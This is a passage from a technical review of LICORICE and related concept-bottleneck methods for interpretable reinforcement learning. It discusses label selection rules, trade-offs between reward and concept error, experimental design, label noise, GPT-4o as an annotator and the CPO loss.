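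The games themselves may explain some of this. In DynamicObstacles the obstacles keep moving even when the agent makes no progress, and in Boxing both fighters move constantly, so consecutive states differ more than in DoorKey, where an idle agent can produce a hundred identical images. Active selection also helps little if a random sample already covers the situations that matter. Small differences between versions can also be noise, because reinforcement learning results vary between training runs.

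Ye and colleagues got nearly the same results when they measured disagreement by vote entropy, the entropy of the shares of votes that each value receives, instead of the variation ratio. For a single yes-or-no concept, both measures rank states in the same order. Splits of five to none, four to one and three to two have variation ratios of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and entropies of 0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits. The rankings can differ only for concepts with more than two values, or when a score adds up several concepts. For example, two four-to-one splits have the same total variation ratio as one three-to-two split, but about 1.5 times the entropy.

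Results on images are similar. The model in *Concepts Worth Having* predicts each concept with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty. At each step, the random version labels all the concepts in 60 new images. The active version draws 95 images and labels only the most uncertain concepts in them, so both versions label the same number of concept values. The table gives the F1 score for concept prediction after the equivalent of 340 fully labelled images. F1 penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. CLIP and DINO are the pretrained networks that supplied the image features.

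| Images | CLIP, active | CLIP, random | DINO, active | DINO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured 3D shapes | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Faces | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Skin lesions | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Active selection was ahead on all four datasets with CLIP and on none with DINO, so its value seems to depend on the features used to estimate uncertainty. The selection tested was also mild, since the active version chose its images at random and discarded only the least uncertain 37% of their concept values, whereas LICORICE with τ = 10 would discard 90% of its candidates.

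### Uncertain concepts and costly ones

All the rules that LICORICE uses are based on how unsure the models are about a concept, not on how a mistake would affect the agent. Suppose the five models split three to two on whether the door is open in two different states, so the variation ratio is 0.4 in both. In the first state, the agent is in a far corner and has not yet found the key. It would take the same action either way, so a mistake does no harm. In the second, the agent is at the door with the key, and a mistake could make it walk into the closed door instead of toggling it.

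A value-aware rule would compare the actions that follow from the disputed concepts. One simple version runs each model's list of concepts through the action head *f* and scores the state by the gap in Q-value between the best and worst of the resulting actions. In the corner, the score is 0. At the closed door, in the version of DoorKey that pays 1 at the goal, toggling has a Q-value of 0.951 and moving forward has 0.941, so the score is 0.010. The gap is small because it counts only one wrong move, but the rule still correctly ranks the door above the corner.

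Raman and colleagues use a similar idea to choose which concepts to include in the list. In one of their proofs, a policy that can't distinguish two states that need different actions gets only half of the reward available from the pair. But they select whole concepts rather than individual labels, and no published reinforcement learning study appears to have chosen which concept labels to collect based on their effect on reward.

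The nearest recent work concerns medical diagnosis. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, start with a trained concept predictor and decide which of its outputs to consult for a given patient's image. Their rule prefers concepts that separate cases with different diagnoses, even if much about the image remains unknown. For each concept *m*, it computes

Σₐ P(*a*)³ × *G*(*a*),

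where *a* runs over the possible answers, P(*a*) is the probability of that answer, and *G*(*a*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis that would remain after it. *G* is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the diagnoses. The rule picks the concept with the lowest total.

The formula also works with actions in place of diagnoses. Suppose the agent is at the door, holding the key. The door is equally likely to be open or closed, and the key's recorded row is equally likely to take any of four values. An answer about the door determines the best action, so *G* is 0 and the total is 0. An answer about the key's row leaves two actions equally likely to be best, so *G* is 0.5 and the total is 4 × (1/4)³ × 0.5 = 0.031. The rule therefore selects the door. Choosing the most uncertain concept would select the row instead, because it has 2 bits of entropy and the door has 1.

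On five medical imaging datasets, 9.6% of ReCAP's correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept, compared with 27.1% for the strongest earlier method. Two earlier methods that avoided uncertain concepts did worse on average than one that ignored uncertainty, which suggests that uncertainty is a poor indicator of error. However, ReCAP chooses among predictions at test time and doesn't acquire labels for training.

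A value-aware rule could also leave some concepts wrong indefinitely, because it would request no labels for states where a wrong concept doesn't change the action. This would be a drawback for people who want to read the concepts. Choosing the acquisition function is therefore another way to weight reward against concept accuracy, even in a method like LICORICE that has no λ.

### Buying one concept at a time

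*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares an uncertainty-based rule with one that also accounts for influence on reward. It tests them on a reward model with a concept bottleneck. Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. The paper's model learns what the reward is, whereas a DoorKey agent gets its reward from the game and learns how to act. The model also trains on a fixed collection of answers, so nothing it learns changes which examples it will see next.

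The model has two parts. One reads a prompt and an answer and predicts a score and a variance for each of ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. The other reads only the prompt and sets a weight for each concept. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, and the probability that a person prefers answer *y* to answer *y*′ is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). If *y* scores 1 higher than *y*′ on helpfulness (weight 0.8) and 0.5 lower on verbosity (weight 0.2), and the answers score the same on every other concept, the difference in reward is 0.7 and the probability is 0.67.

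A label in this study says which of two answers is better on one concept. The procedure can therefore ask about the honesty of one pair and the readability of another, without paying for all ten concepts. Laguna and colleagues compared four ways of choosing these labels:

- **Random:** any pair of answers and any concept.
- **Variance:** the concept with the highest predicted variance in the difference between the two answers.
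- **Influence-weighted:** the change in the reward difference when the experimenters fix the concept at a set value, plus 0.1 times the variance.
- **Expected information gain:** how much the label should reduce uncertainty about the model itself.

The last of these is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, taken over plausible versions of the model. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the score negative or zero.) Suppose every version gives a probability of 0.5 that the first answer is more honest. Both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0, because all the versions make the same prediction. If half of the versions give 0.95 and half give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but each version has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The gain is 0.71 bits, because the label will show which versions are wrong.

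The experiments used UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels instead of people. The overall preferences were a linear combination of the same ten concepts, so the concept list was complete by construction. The procedure acquired 320 samples, apparently in each training episode. Laguna and colleagues repeated every comparison with five random seeds.

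Choosing labels by expected information gain raised concept accuracy fastest, and the influence-weighted score came second. Choosing them by variance made no significant difference. The model predicted preferences about equally well under all four rules, so the gains in concept accuracy didn't improve its performance on the task. Similarly, spreading LICORICE's labels over several rounds improved concept accuracy in DoorKey but not reward.

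This is weak evidence against value-aware selection, because the influence-weighted score has a flaw. If the experimenters fix the concept at the same value for both answers, the influence term reduces to the concept's weight times the predicted difference between the answers. The term is therefore large when the model predicts a clear difference and zero when it predicts none. With a weight of 2, a predicted difference of 1.5 and a variance of 0.1, the score is 3.01, although the label will almost certainly confirm the prediction. With a predicted difference of 0 and a variance of 1, the score is only 0.1. If the score multiplied influence by uncertainty instead of adding them, a label would have to be both informative and important to score highly.

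The gains also depended on the language model that turned the text into numbers. With Llama 2, which came out before UltraFeedback, choosing labels well helped. With Llama 3, which was probably trained on the dataset, extra concept labels brought little or no improvement, whichever rule was used to choose them. Laguna and colleagues think the concepts were already easy to read from Llama 3's representations.

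Whether to request single values or full states in a game depends on how annotators spend their time. Suppose a person needs four seconds to take in a DoorKey image and half a second to enter each value. Labeling a full state of 12 values then takes 10 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds per value, while labeling a single value takes 4.5 seconds. Values requested singly would have to be more than five times as useful on average to justify the extra time. If the annotator is a program that charges by the question, requesting single values could easily be the better choice.

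## How much reward a unit of concept error is worth

A designer who has trained several agents, with different weights, schedules or labelling rules, has to choose one. They can rule out any agent that another dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on both reward and concept error and better on one of them. In DoorKey, LICORICE with several rounds dominates the single-round version, because it earns the same reward with a concept error of 0.05 instead of 0.09.

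If neither agent dominates, the choice depends on how much reward a person would give up for more accurate concepts. The simplest way to express this is a score:

score = *R* − *w* × concept error

Here *R* is the normalised reward, measured as a fraction of what an agent given the true concepts earns, and *w* is the exchange rate. At *w* = 0.5, lowering concept error by 0.1 is worth as much as raising *R* by 0.05. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this kind of rate a value trade-off, meaning how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another.

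For any positive *w*, the agent with the highest score is undominated, since an agent that dominated it would score higher. But an undominated agent may not score highest at any *w*. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the Pareto front, which contains every undominated policy, from the convex hull, which contains only those that score highest for some set of weights. Choosing by score can therefore miss a reasonable compromise, just as a weighted sum of losses can during training.

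Ye and colleagues used the score to choose *M*, the number of rounds in LICORICE. They subtracted concept error directly from reward (*w* = 1) because the two had similar magnitudes, and kept the *M* with the highest result.

### The main comparison

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE in five games against three simpler ways of using the same label budget. Sequential-Q labels the first states the agent visits. Disagreement-Q also uses its budget at the start of training, but it picks states on which several concept models disagree. Random-Q labels states at random points during training. They also compared LICORICE with the concept policy of Zabounidis and colleagues, which had no label limit and used 1 million to 15 million labels, depending on the game. The largest budget for the other methods was 5,000 labels, 0.5% of the smallest of those totals.

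| Game | Label budget | How concept error is counted |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | mean squared error |
| DoorKey | 300 | share of values wrong |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | share of values wrong |
| Boxing | 3,000 | share of values wrong, allowing 5 pixels |
| Pong | 5,000 | share of values not exactly right |

Each method was run with five random seeds. At these label budgets, LICORICE earned about 99% or more of the maximum reward. Its concept error was 0.02 in PixelCartPole, 0.05 in DoorKey and 0.24 in Pong. The abstract's claim that the savings in labels come "at no cost to performance" refers to reward. An error of 0.24 makes the concepts less reliable for anyone who wants to read them, though how much less depends on how Pong's concepts are scored.

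### Two agents that swap places

In Boxing, Sequential-Q earned a reward of 0.87 with a concept error of 0.32, and Disagreement-Q earned 0.83 with an error of 0.20. (LICORICE earned more than both, so this compares the runners-up.) Disagreement-Q's reward is 0.04 lower and its concept error is 0.12 lower, so the two methods tie at *w* = 0.04 ÷ 0.12 = 1/3.

| Exchange rate *w* | Sequential-Q | Disagreement-Q |
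|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1/3 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Sequential-Q is the better choice for someone who only wants the agent to win fights. Someone who plans to correct the agent's concepts during play would probably set *w* above 1/3 and choose Disagreement-Q. Disagreement-Q is ahead by 0.08 under the rule that Ye and colleagues used for *M*.

That ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the results vary across seeds by more than the gap between the averages. Suppose each method's reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 from run to run. With five runs each, a 95% interval for the difference in reward is about 0.04 ± 0.07. Even if the concept errors were known exactly, the two methods could tie at any *w* up to 0.9, or Disagreement-Q could be ahead on both measures.

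More runs would narrow the interval, and pairing the runs might too. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, recommends comparing two algorithms seed by seed and reporting an interval for the difference. If a seed gives both agents a hard start, both do badly and the difference between them barely changes. For example, suppose one method earns rewards of 0.95, 0.90, 0.87, 0.84 and 0.79 on five seeds, and the other earns 0.92, 0.85, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.75 on the same seeds. The averages are again 0.87 and 0.83. The difference is 0.04 ± 0.09 if we treat these as ten unrelated runs, but 0.04 ± 0.01 if we treat them as five pairs.

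Pairing runs by seed helps only if the shared seed gives both runs similar random outcomes. The guide notes that initializing networks of different sizes draws different numbers of random values, so using a single seed for everything can give the agents different starting states. It suggests separate seeds for the agent and the environment. Even that might not help much in LICORICE's games, since the agents soon behave differently and see different states.

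### Similar size is not equal importance

Even when reward and concept error both range from 0 to 1, a person may care more about one than the other. Their effects on the score can also differ, because each effect depends on how much that quantity varies between the agents being compared. As LICORICE's budget grows in PixelCartPole, reward rises by 0.72 and concept error falls by 0.13, so at *w* = 1 reward accounts for 85% of the change in score. In Pong, between 1,000 and 5,000 labels, reward rises by 0.01 and concept error falls by 0.41, so at the same *w* concept error accounts for 98% of the change.

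Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, explain that a weight must reflect the range of a measure as well as its importance, and complain that many decision analysts consider only importance. They find that students say they understand the point and then go back to weighting by importance. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on the same habit. When people directly stated each attribute's importance, their weights did not change with the range of outcomes, although they should have.

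The remedy is to ask about a specific improvement, or "swing", from the worst level on offer to the best. For concept-based agents, the question could be how much reward a person would give up to go from the highest concept error among the agents to the lowest. Dividing the answer by the fall in error gives *w*. If a person would give up 0.2 of reward in PixelCartPole to go from an error of 0.15 to 0.02, then *w* = 0.2 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 1.5. If the same person would also give up 0.2 in Pong to go from 0.65 to 0.24, then *w* = 0.2 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.5. So *w* is about three times as large in PixelCartPole, even though the person would give up the same reward for the full swing in either game.

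Using a single *w* across these games is also a problem because PixelCartPole's squared errors are on a different scale from the other games' error rates and can exceed 1. Squaring also makes the same reduction in a miss count for more when the miss is larger. Reducing a miss from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the squared error by 0.07, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.03.

The average error over PixelCartPole's four concepts also doesn't show which concepts the error comes from. An average of 0.02 means that the four squared errors add up to 0.08. If all of that came from the cart's velocity, the predictor would typically be off by 0.28 units of speed, which may hardly matter. If it all came from the pole's angle, measured in radians as in standard CartPole, the predictor would typically be off by 0.28 radians, or 16 degrees. A standard CartPole episode ends when the pole tilts by more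 than 12 degrees. An agent with random errors of that size could not keep the pole balanced, so LICORICE's reward of 1.00 suggests that most of its error comes from other concepts.

Ye and colleagues used *w* = 1 to choose *M*, which may have done little harm. Several rounds beat one at every positive *w* in DoorKey, and at any plausible *w* in PixelCartPole, where the concept errors are too small to make up for the reward that a single round loses. The value of *w* matters more in a game like Boxing, where a method can be better on one measure and worse on the other.

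### What the later labels buy

The results at different budgets show how much a person gets for more labelling.

| Game and budget | Reward | Concept error | Score at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole, small budget | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| PixelCartPole, full budget | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Pong, 1,000 labels | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Pong, 5,000 labels | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

In PixelCartPole, reward and concept accuracy improve together. Balancing a pole requires fairly exact concept values, so labels that make the concepts more accurate also increase reward. A designer can therefore decide how many labels to collect without choosing a *w*.

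In Pong, the agent plays almost perfectly after 1,000 labels. The next 4,000 improve almost nothing except concept accuracy, for a total gain of 0.01 + 0.41*w*. That gain is 0.42 for someone with *w* = 1, but only 0.01 for someone who never looks at the concepts. At ten seconds a label, the extra labels would take a person about 11 hours. Reward curves alone can't show whether that time is well spent, because the answer depends on *w*.

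An agent can get 65% of its concept values wrong in Pong and still earn 99% of the maximum reward, probably largely because of how concept errors are counted. Pong's concepts count as correct only if they match exactly, so predicting the ball at pixel 81 when it is at pixel 80 counts as the same error as predicting it at the other end of the screen. In Boxing, a prediction within 5 pixels counts as correct.

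We can estimate roughly how much the rule could matter by assuming that every concept is a position in pixels and that the predictor's estimates follow a bell curve around the true value before it rounds them to whole pixels. An exact-match error of 0.65 then implies a standard deviation of 1.1 pixels, and an error of 0.24 implies one of 0.43 pixels. With Boxing's allowance, both predictors would have an error of practically zero. The 4,000 extra labels would have reduced a typical miss from about one pixel to less than half a pixel, a difference no human reader would notice.

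Under the same model, Boxing's errors look worse. If 20% of values miss by more than 5 pixels, the standard deviation must be about 4.3 pixels, ten times that of the Pong predictor with a concept error of 0.24. Judged by concept error alone, Disagreement-Q's concepts in Boxing (0.20) look slightly better than LICORICE's in Pong.

Real misses may not follow a bell curve. A predictor could be exactly right three times out of four and far off otherwise, and its exact-match error would still be about 0.25. A high reward makes this pattern less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an agent that often lost track of the ball would lose points. A high reward is also compatible with consistent mistakes, because the action head can learn to compensate for them. A predictor that always places the ball three pixels too low has an exact-match error of 100% on that concept. The typical miss in pixels,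 or the error at several tolerances, would show which pattern occurs.

### Budgets that stop when one method succeeds

Ye and colleagues raised the label budget in each game until LICORICE reached 99% of the maximum reward. In Pong, they also required a concept error below 0.25.

Increasing the label budget until LICORICE reaches a reward of about 0.99 is a sensible way to find out how many labels it needs. The finding is therefore the final budget, more than the reward. The other methods were tested at this same budget, which was chosen to be just large enough for LICORICE, and a method that needed slightly fewer or slightly more labels would look quite different under another stopping rule.

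In DynamicObstacles, for example, Disagreement-Q reaches a reward of 0.99 with 200 labels, while LICORICE needs 300. Disagreement-Q would have come out ahead if the budget had stopped rising at 200 labels, but the comparison was made at 300, where its advantage no longer shows. A method that collects all its labels at the start may suit this game, since LICORICE with a single round reached a reward of 1.00 with no concept error.

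Stopping at the first success also favours lucky runs. Suppose a method's true average reward is 0.97 at four successive budgets, and the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.02. The measured average then has a 16% chance of reaching 0.99 at each budget, and a 50% chance of doing so at least once over the four. Repeating the last budget with new seeds would show whether the success was real. In PixelCartPole, the rise from 0.28 to 1.00 is much too large to be this kind of luck, but luck could easily explain a budget of 300 instead of 400.

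With the reward condition alone, the budget in Pong would have stopped at 1,000 labels or fewer, and LICORICE would have gone into the comparison with a concept error of 0.65. Ye and colleagues also set a limit on concept error, evidently because they did not want to present such an agent as interpretable. But a limit does not give an exchange rate between reward and concept error. Under a limit of 0.25, no amount of reward compensates for an error of 0.26, and an improvement from 0.24 to 0.10 is worth nothing. The level of the limit also means little without the scoring rule, since LICORICE might have met it with far fewer labels if the rule had allowed errors of up to 5 pixels.

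### Choosing the number of rounds

Picking the best of several values of *M* also inflates its score, because each score is an average over only a few runs and the highest tends to be partly luck. Suppose four values of *M* are equally good and the score has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. Averages over five runs then have a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the best of the four will on average look 0.046 better than it is. Sequential-Q has no number of rounds to choose, so its score is not inflated this way.

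*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured this effect on small control tasks using DQN, a standard algorithm. It compared tuning settings separately for each task with choosing one setting for all tasks. With ten seeds or fewer, which is common in published work, separate tuning overestimated performance by several times as much as using one setting did. The bias of both procedures approached zero as the number of seeds grew.

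*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the usual remedy, which is to choose the setting on one group of seeds and rerun the best one on new seeds. Ye and colleagues list only five seeds, so they probably chose *M* on the same runs they report in the comparison. The likely bias is a few hundredths, which is too small to change the conclusion in PixelCartPole, where using several rounds earns 0.47 more reward than using one. But it is about as large as the gap between Sequential-Q and Disagreement-Q in Boxing, so differences of that size between LICORICE and another method would need new runs to confirm.

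On DynamicObstacles, the single-round version scores 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00, while LICORICE scores at most 0.99 because its reward is 0.99. Applied strictly to candidates that included one round, the selection rule would have picked it. But a difference of 0.01 is almost certainly noise, and choosing *M* by differences this small amounts to choosing it at random.

### What a fair report would contain

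Hayes and colleagues object to fixing the weights between objectives in advance, because engineers then have to guess the preferences of the people affected. They prefer to compute a set of good policies and let those people choose. Their example is controlling a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and lose little torque. A first study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. A second tried several ways of combining them and found some policies better than the first study's. More recently, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) presents a method meant to cover the best policies for every linear weighting of safety, time and energy in truck driving.

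Papers on concept-based agents could similarly report every undominated agent at each budget and value of *M* tested, instead of only the one with the highest *R* − concept error. Readers could then apply their own *w*. The papers could also give the range of *w* over which each agent scores highest. For the two Boxing baselines, Sequential-Q scores higher when *w* is below 1/3, and Disagreement-Q when it is above. An interval around 1/3, estimated from paired runs on fresh seeds, would show how reliable that threshold is.

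Curves of reward and concept error against the number of labels should cover every method, not just the one the paper proposes. Readers could then compare the methods at 200 labels or at 5,000, so no stopping rule would be needed. Comparing LICORICE with four other methods in five games makes 20 comparisons on each measure. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 would look significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good, so the intervals should be wider than for a single comparison.

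Evaluations should report the error on each concept separately. In DoorKey, LICORICE's average error of 0.05 could mean that each concept is wrong in 5% of states, or that the state of the door is wrong in 60% of them and every other concept is always right. A person who relies on the door concept needs to know which. The score can then weight each error separately, as *R* − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is the error on concept *i* and *w*ᵢ is how much reward a unit of that error is worth.

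Each error also needs a reference point. If the door is open in 10% of states, a predictor that always outputs "closed" has an error of 0.10 on that concept, so an error of 0.09 is only slightly better. For continuous concepts, the natural reference is a predictor that always outputs the average value. Dividing each error by the reference predictor's error would put squared errors and misclassification rates on a more comparable scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a constant guess.

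Individual runs matter to anyone with a firm limit on concept error. Suppose five runs have errors of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.42. Their average is 0.10, so under an exchange rate they count the same as five runs at 0.10. But if someone deploys one of these agents and can't use an error above 0.15, they have a one in five chance of getting a useless agent. Hayes and colleagues point out more generally that judging the average outcome can give a different answer from judging each outcome and then averaging the judgements, unless the judgement is linear.

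A paper that uses a single score to select an agent should state *w*, who chose it and which improvement they had in mind. Readers can disagree with a claim such as "We would give up 0.05 of reward to reduce the share of wrong door values from 20% to 10%", which gives *w* = 0.5 for that concept.

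## Wrong labels, machine labels and concepts without labels

The results so far assume that the annotator is always right. In the main LICORICE experiments, the labels came from the games instead of a person. Ye and colleagues read exact values from the source code of PixelCartPole, DoorKey and DynamicObstacles. In Boxing and Pong, they used values that programs recover from the running game, which adds a little noise in Boxing. The experiments therefore show how many correct labels an agent needs, but not how well it would learn from a person's labels.

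After labelling 200 nearly identical grids, a tired annotator may repeat the previous image's direction by mistake. Even careful annotators may disagree, for example about which pixel is the centre of a boxer. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, cite a finding that 12% of the animal pictures in one part of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, have the wrong label, and they expect concept labels to be worse. They also point out that training can make correct labels wrong, because programs often crop images at random and may cut off the wing that a label describes. Shifting a Pong frame by three pixels would likewise make its position labels wrong.

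### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose an annotator mislabels "door open" in 20% of states, at random. A predictor that learns the majority label from five similar states is wrong 5.8% of the time, and one that learns it from 15 is wrong 0.4% of the time. Random mistakes therefore have the same effect as having fewer labels, and more labels make up for them.

Systematic mistakes depend on what is in the image. If the annotator marks the door as closed whenever the agent stands in the doorway, the predictor learns that rule, and more labels only teach it more firmly. Labels held back for testing contain the same mistake, so the test doesn't reveal it. For a continuous concept, the average of *n* labels has an expected squared error of

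*b*² + σ²/*n*,

where *b* is the annotator's constant bias and σ² is the variance of the random misses. Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows.

When labeling mistakes all go in one direction, a predictor trained on the labels can have a higher error rate than the labels themselves. Suppose the door is open in 10% of states, and the annotator marks 60% of open doors as closed but never marks a closed door as open. The label error is 0.06. Most open doors are labeled "closed", so a predictor that outputs the most likely value always outputs "closed", and its concept error is 0.10.

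*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured how much wrong labels harm image classifiers. On the bird photographs, 10% noise lowered accuracy by 16.6% and 30% noise lowered it by 51%. On animal photographs, 30% noise lowered it by only 9.4%. Almost all of the harm came from errors in the concept labels rather than the species labels.

The bird dataset may be so sensitive to wrong labels because only about 22 of its 112 attributes (20%) are present in any one picture. Flipping each value with a probability of 10% removes about two of those 22 and adds about nine false ones, so nearly a third of the attributes marked as present are wrong.

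### GPT-4o as the annotator

Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, as a machine annotator. Whenever LICORICE requested a label, they sent GPT-4o the image with a list of concepts to fill in. For DoorKey, they explained the grid's coordinates and asked GPT-4o to give the key's position as (0, 0) if the key was gone. For games with motion, they sent two frames (Boxing) or four (PixelCartPole and Pong). They measured label error on 50 states per run.

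| Game | Label error | Concept error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| DoorKey | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Boxing | 0.79–0.82 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Pong | 0.87–0.88 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.13 |

(The ranges cover small differences between the paper's own tables.) With correct labels, the agents earned at least 0.99 in every game.

In PixelCartPole, the squared error was 0.01 for both the cart's position and the pole's angle, 0.31 for the cart's velocity and 0.63 for the pole's angular velocity. Ye and colleagues describe position and angle as the easier concepts. A squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which for the pole's angle is 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The episode ends when the pole tilts 12 degrees, so even the angle estimates were probably too inaccurate for balancing.

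In DoorKey, GPT-4o got the agent's row wrong in 41% of states and the door's state wrong in 38%. Random guessing would get the row, which has five possible values, wrong 80% of the time and the door's state wrong 50% of the time, so GPT-4o's door labels were closer to chance. Ye and colleagues told GPT-4o that an open door may disappear from the picture, in which case it had to infer the door's position from the gap in the wall.

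On the smaller DynamicObstacles grid, GPT-4o got each of the agent's coordinates wrong in only 3–4% of states. It got the agent's direction wrong in 20% and the obstacles' coordinates wrong in 8–22%.

In Boxing, 67–93% of the coordinates were wrong even with an allowance of 5 pixels, compared with about 94% for random guessing. The trained predictor did worse than guessing, perhaps because it converged on a few values that GPT-4o often gave.

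In Pong, GPT-4o almost never gave the ball's exact position. The prompt may partly explain this, because it defined *x* as increasing downwards and *y* as increasing to the right, the reverse of the usual convention. An answer in the usual order would count as wrong even if GPT-4o had located the ball perfectly.

These results come from one 2024 model with one prompt per game, and vision models have improved a lot since, so they are a poor guide to which games a current model could label. A designer can test a newer model on a game by labelling 50 states by hand, which takes about eight minutes at ten seconds each, and comparing those labels with the model's. In DoorKey, that gives 600 values, enough to measure a label error of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.01.

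### Why more machine labels did not always help

In DoorKey and DynamicObstacles, the predictors ended up with almost the same error as GPT-4o. The table shows how they reached that error, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Game | Labels | Reward | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 100 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.45 |
| DoorKey | 200 | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.33 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 0.31 |
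| DynamicObstacles | 100 | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 0.20 |
| DynamicObstacles | 200 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.13 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.13 |

Reward in DynamicObstacles fell from 0.93 to 0.88 when the budget rose from 200 to 300 labels. Ye and colleagues think such fluctuations probably come from the noise that extra machine labels add. Rewards also varied more between runs at 300 labels than at 200. Ye and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the algorithm may have begun to overfit GPT-4o's mistakes. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the fall in average reward is 0.05 with a 95% interval of ±0.11, so reward may not have fallen at all. By the same calculation, the rise in DynamicObstacles from 100 to 200 labels is 0.66 ± 0.46, and the rise in DoorKey from 200 to 300 is 0.09 ± 0.08.

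In DynamicObstacles, 200 correct labels were enough to learn the concepts, reducing concept error to 0.01. With GPT-4o's labels, the error stayed at 0.13 as the label budget rose from 200 to 300. If GPT-4o's mistakes were random, the predictor should have averaged some of them out and become more accurate than GPT-4o. The mistakes were therefore probably systematic, though 300 noisy labels may also be too few for much averaging.

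Reward fell much less than concept accuracy did. The DoorKey agent got about 3.7 of its 12 concept values wrong per state and still earned 0.83, presumably because the action head adapted to consistent mistakes. Disagreement-Q, which uses its whole label budget at the start of training, earned only 0.76 with perfect labels. In this game, the choice of which states to label mattered at least as much for reward as the accuracy of the labels.

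### A loss function that trusts labels less

The usual cross-entropy loss treats every label as true. Penaloza and colleagues replace it with Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), which assumes only that the label is better than a guess from the predictor. They adapted it from a method that trains language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. For a yes-or-no concept, it works as follows:

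1. The predictor gives a probability for each value.
2. The training program draws a value at random from those probabilities.
3. If the drawn value matches the label, the predictor doesn't change.
4. If it differs, the predictor takes an ordinary cross-entropy step towards the label.

In the basic version, the loss for label *c* and drawn value *c*′ is

−log σ(log π(*c*) − log π(*c*′)),

where π is the predictor's probability and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). If *c*′ = *c*, the loss is the constant log 2 and has no gradient. Otherwise π(*c*′) = 1 − π(*c*), and the loss simplifies to −log π(*c*), which is the cross-entropy.

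Let *p* be the probability the predictor gives the label. Cross-entropy pulls the prediction towards the label with strength 1 − *p*. CPO applies the same pull, but only with probability 1 − *p*, so its average strength is (1 − *p*)².

| Probability of the label, *p* | Pull of cross-entropy | Average pull of CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

CPO therefore gives little protection against wrong labels at first. When the predictor gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1, that label still affects training almost as strongly as under cross-entropy. The difference grows as the predictor fits the label, so CPO puts less pressure on it to memorise a mistake completely. The predictor also ends up less confident. If 20% of the labels for identical states are wrong at random, the probability it gives the true value settles at 0.80 under cross-entropy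 and 0.67 under CPO.

Penaloza and colleagues prove that label noise changes CPO's gradient by a smaller distance than cross-entropy's. This doesn't explain much, because CPO's gradients are smaller in general. Multiplying cross-entropy by 0.1 would satisfy the same inequality without making training any more robust.

Their experiments are better evidence. In one, they swapped related bird attributes, much as an annotator might label red wings "brown" in poor light. The table gives species accuracy and the area under the curve (AUC) for concepts. AUC is the chance that a picture with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

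| Attribute groups altered | Species, cross-entropy | Species, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 20% | 0.719 | 0.793 | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 40% | 0.682 | 0.780 | 0.652 | 0.695 |

CPO did better on both measures at every noise level. At 40% noise, it still identified species almost as well as with clean labels, but its concept AUC had fallen from 0.952 to 0.695, so a designer who checked only species accuracy would miss the label errors.

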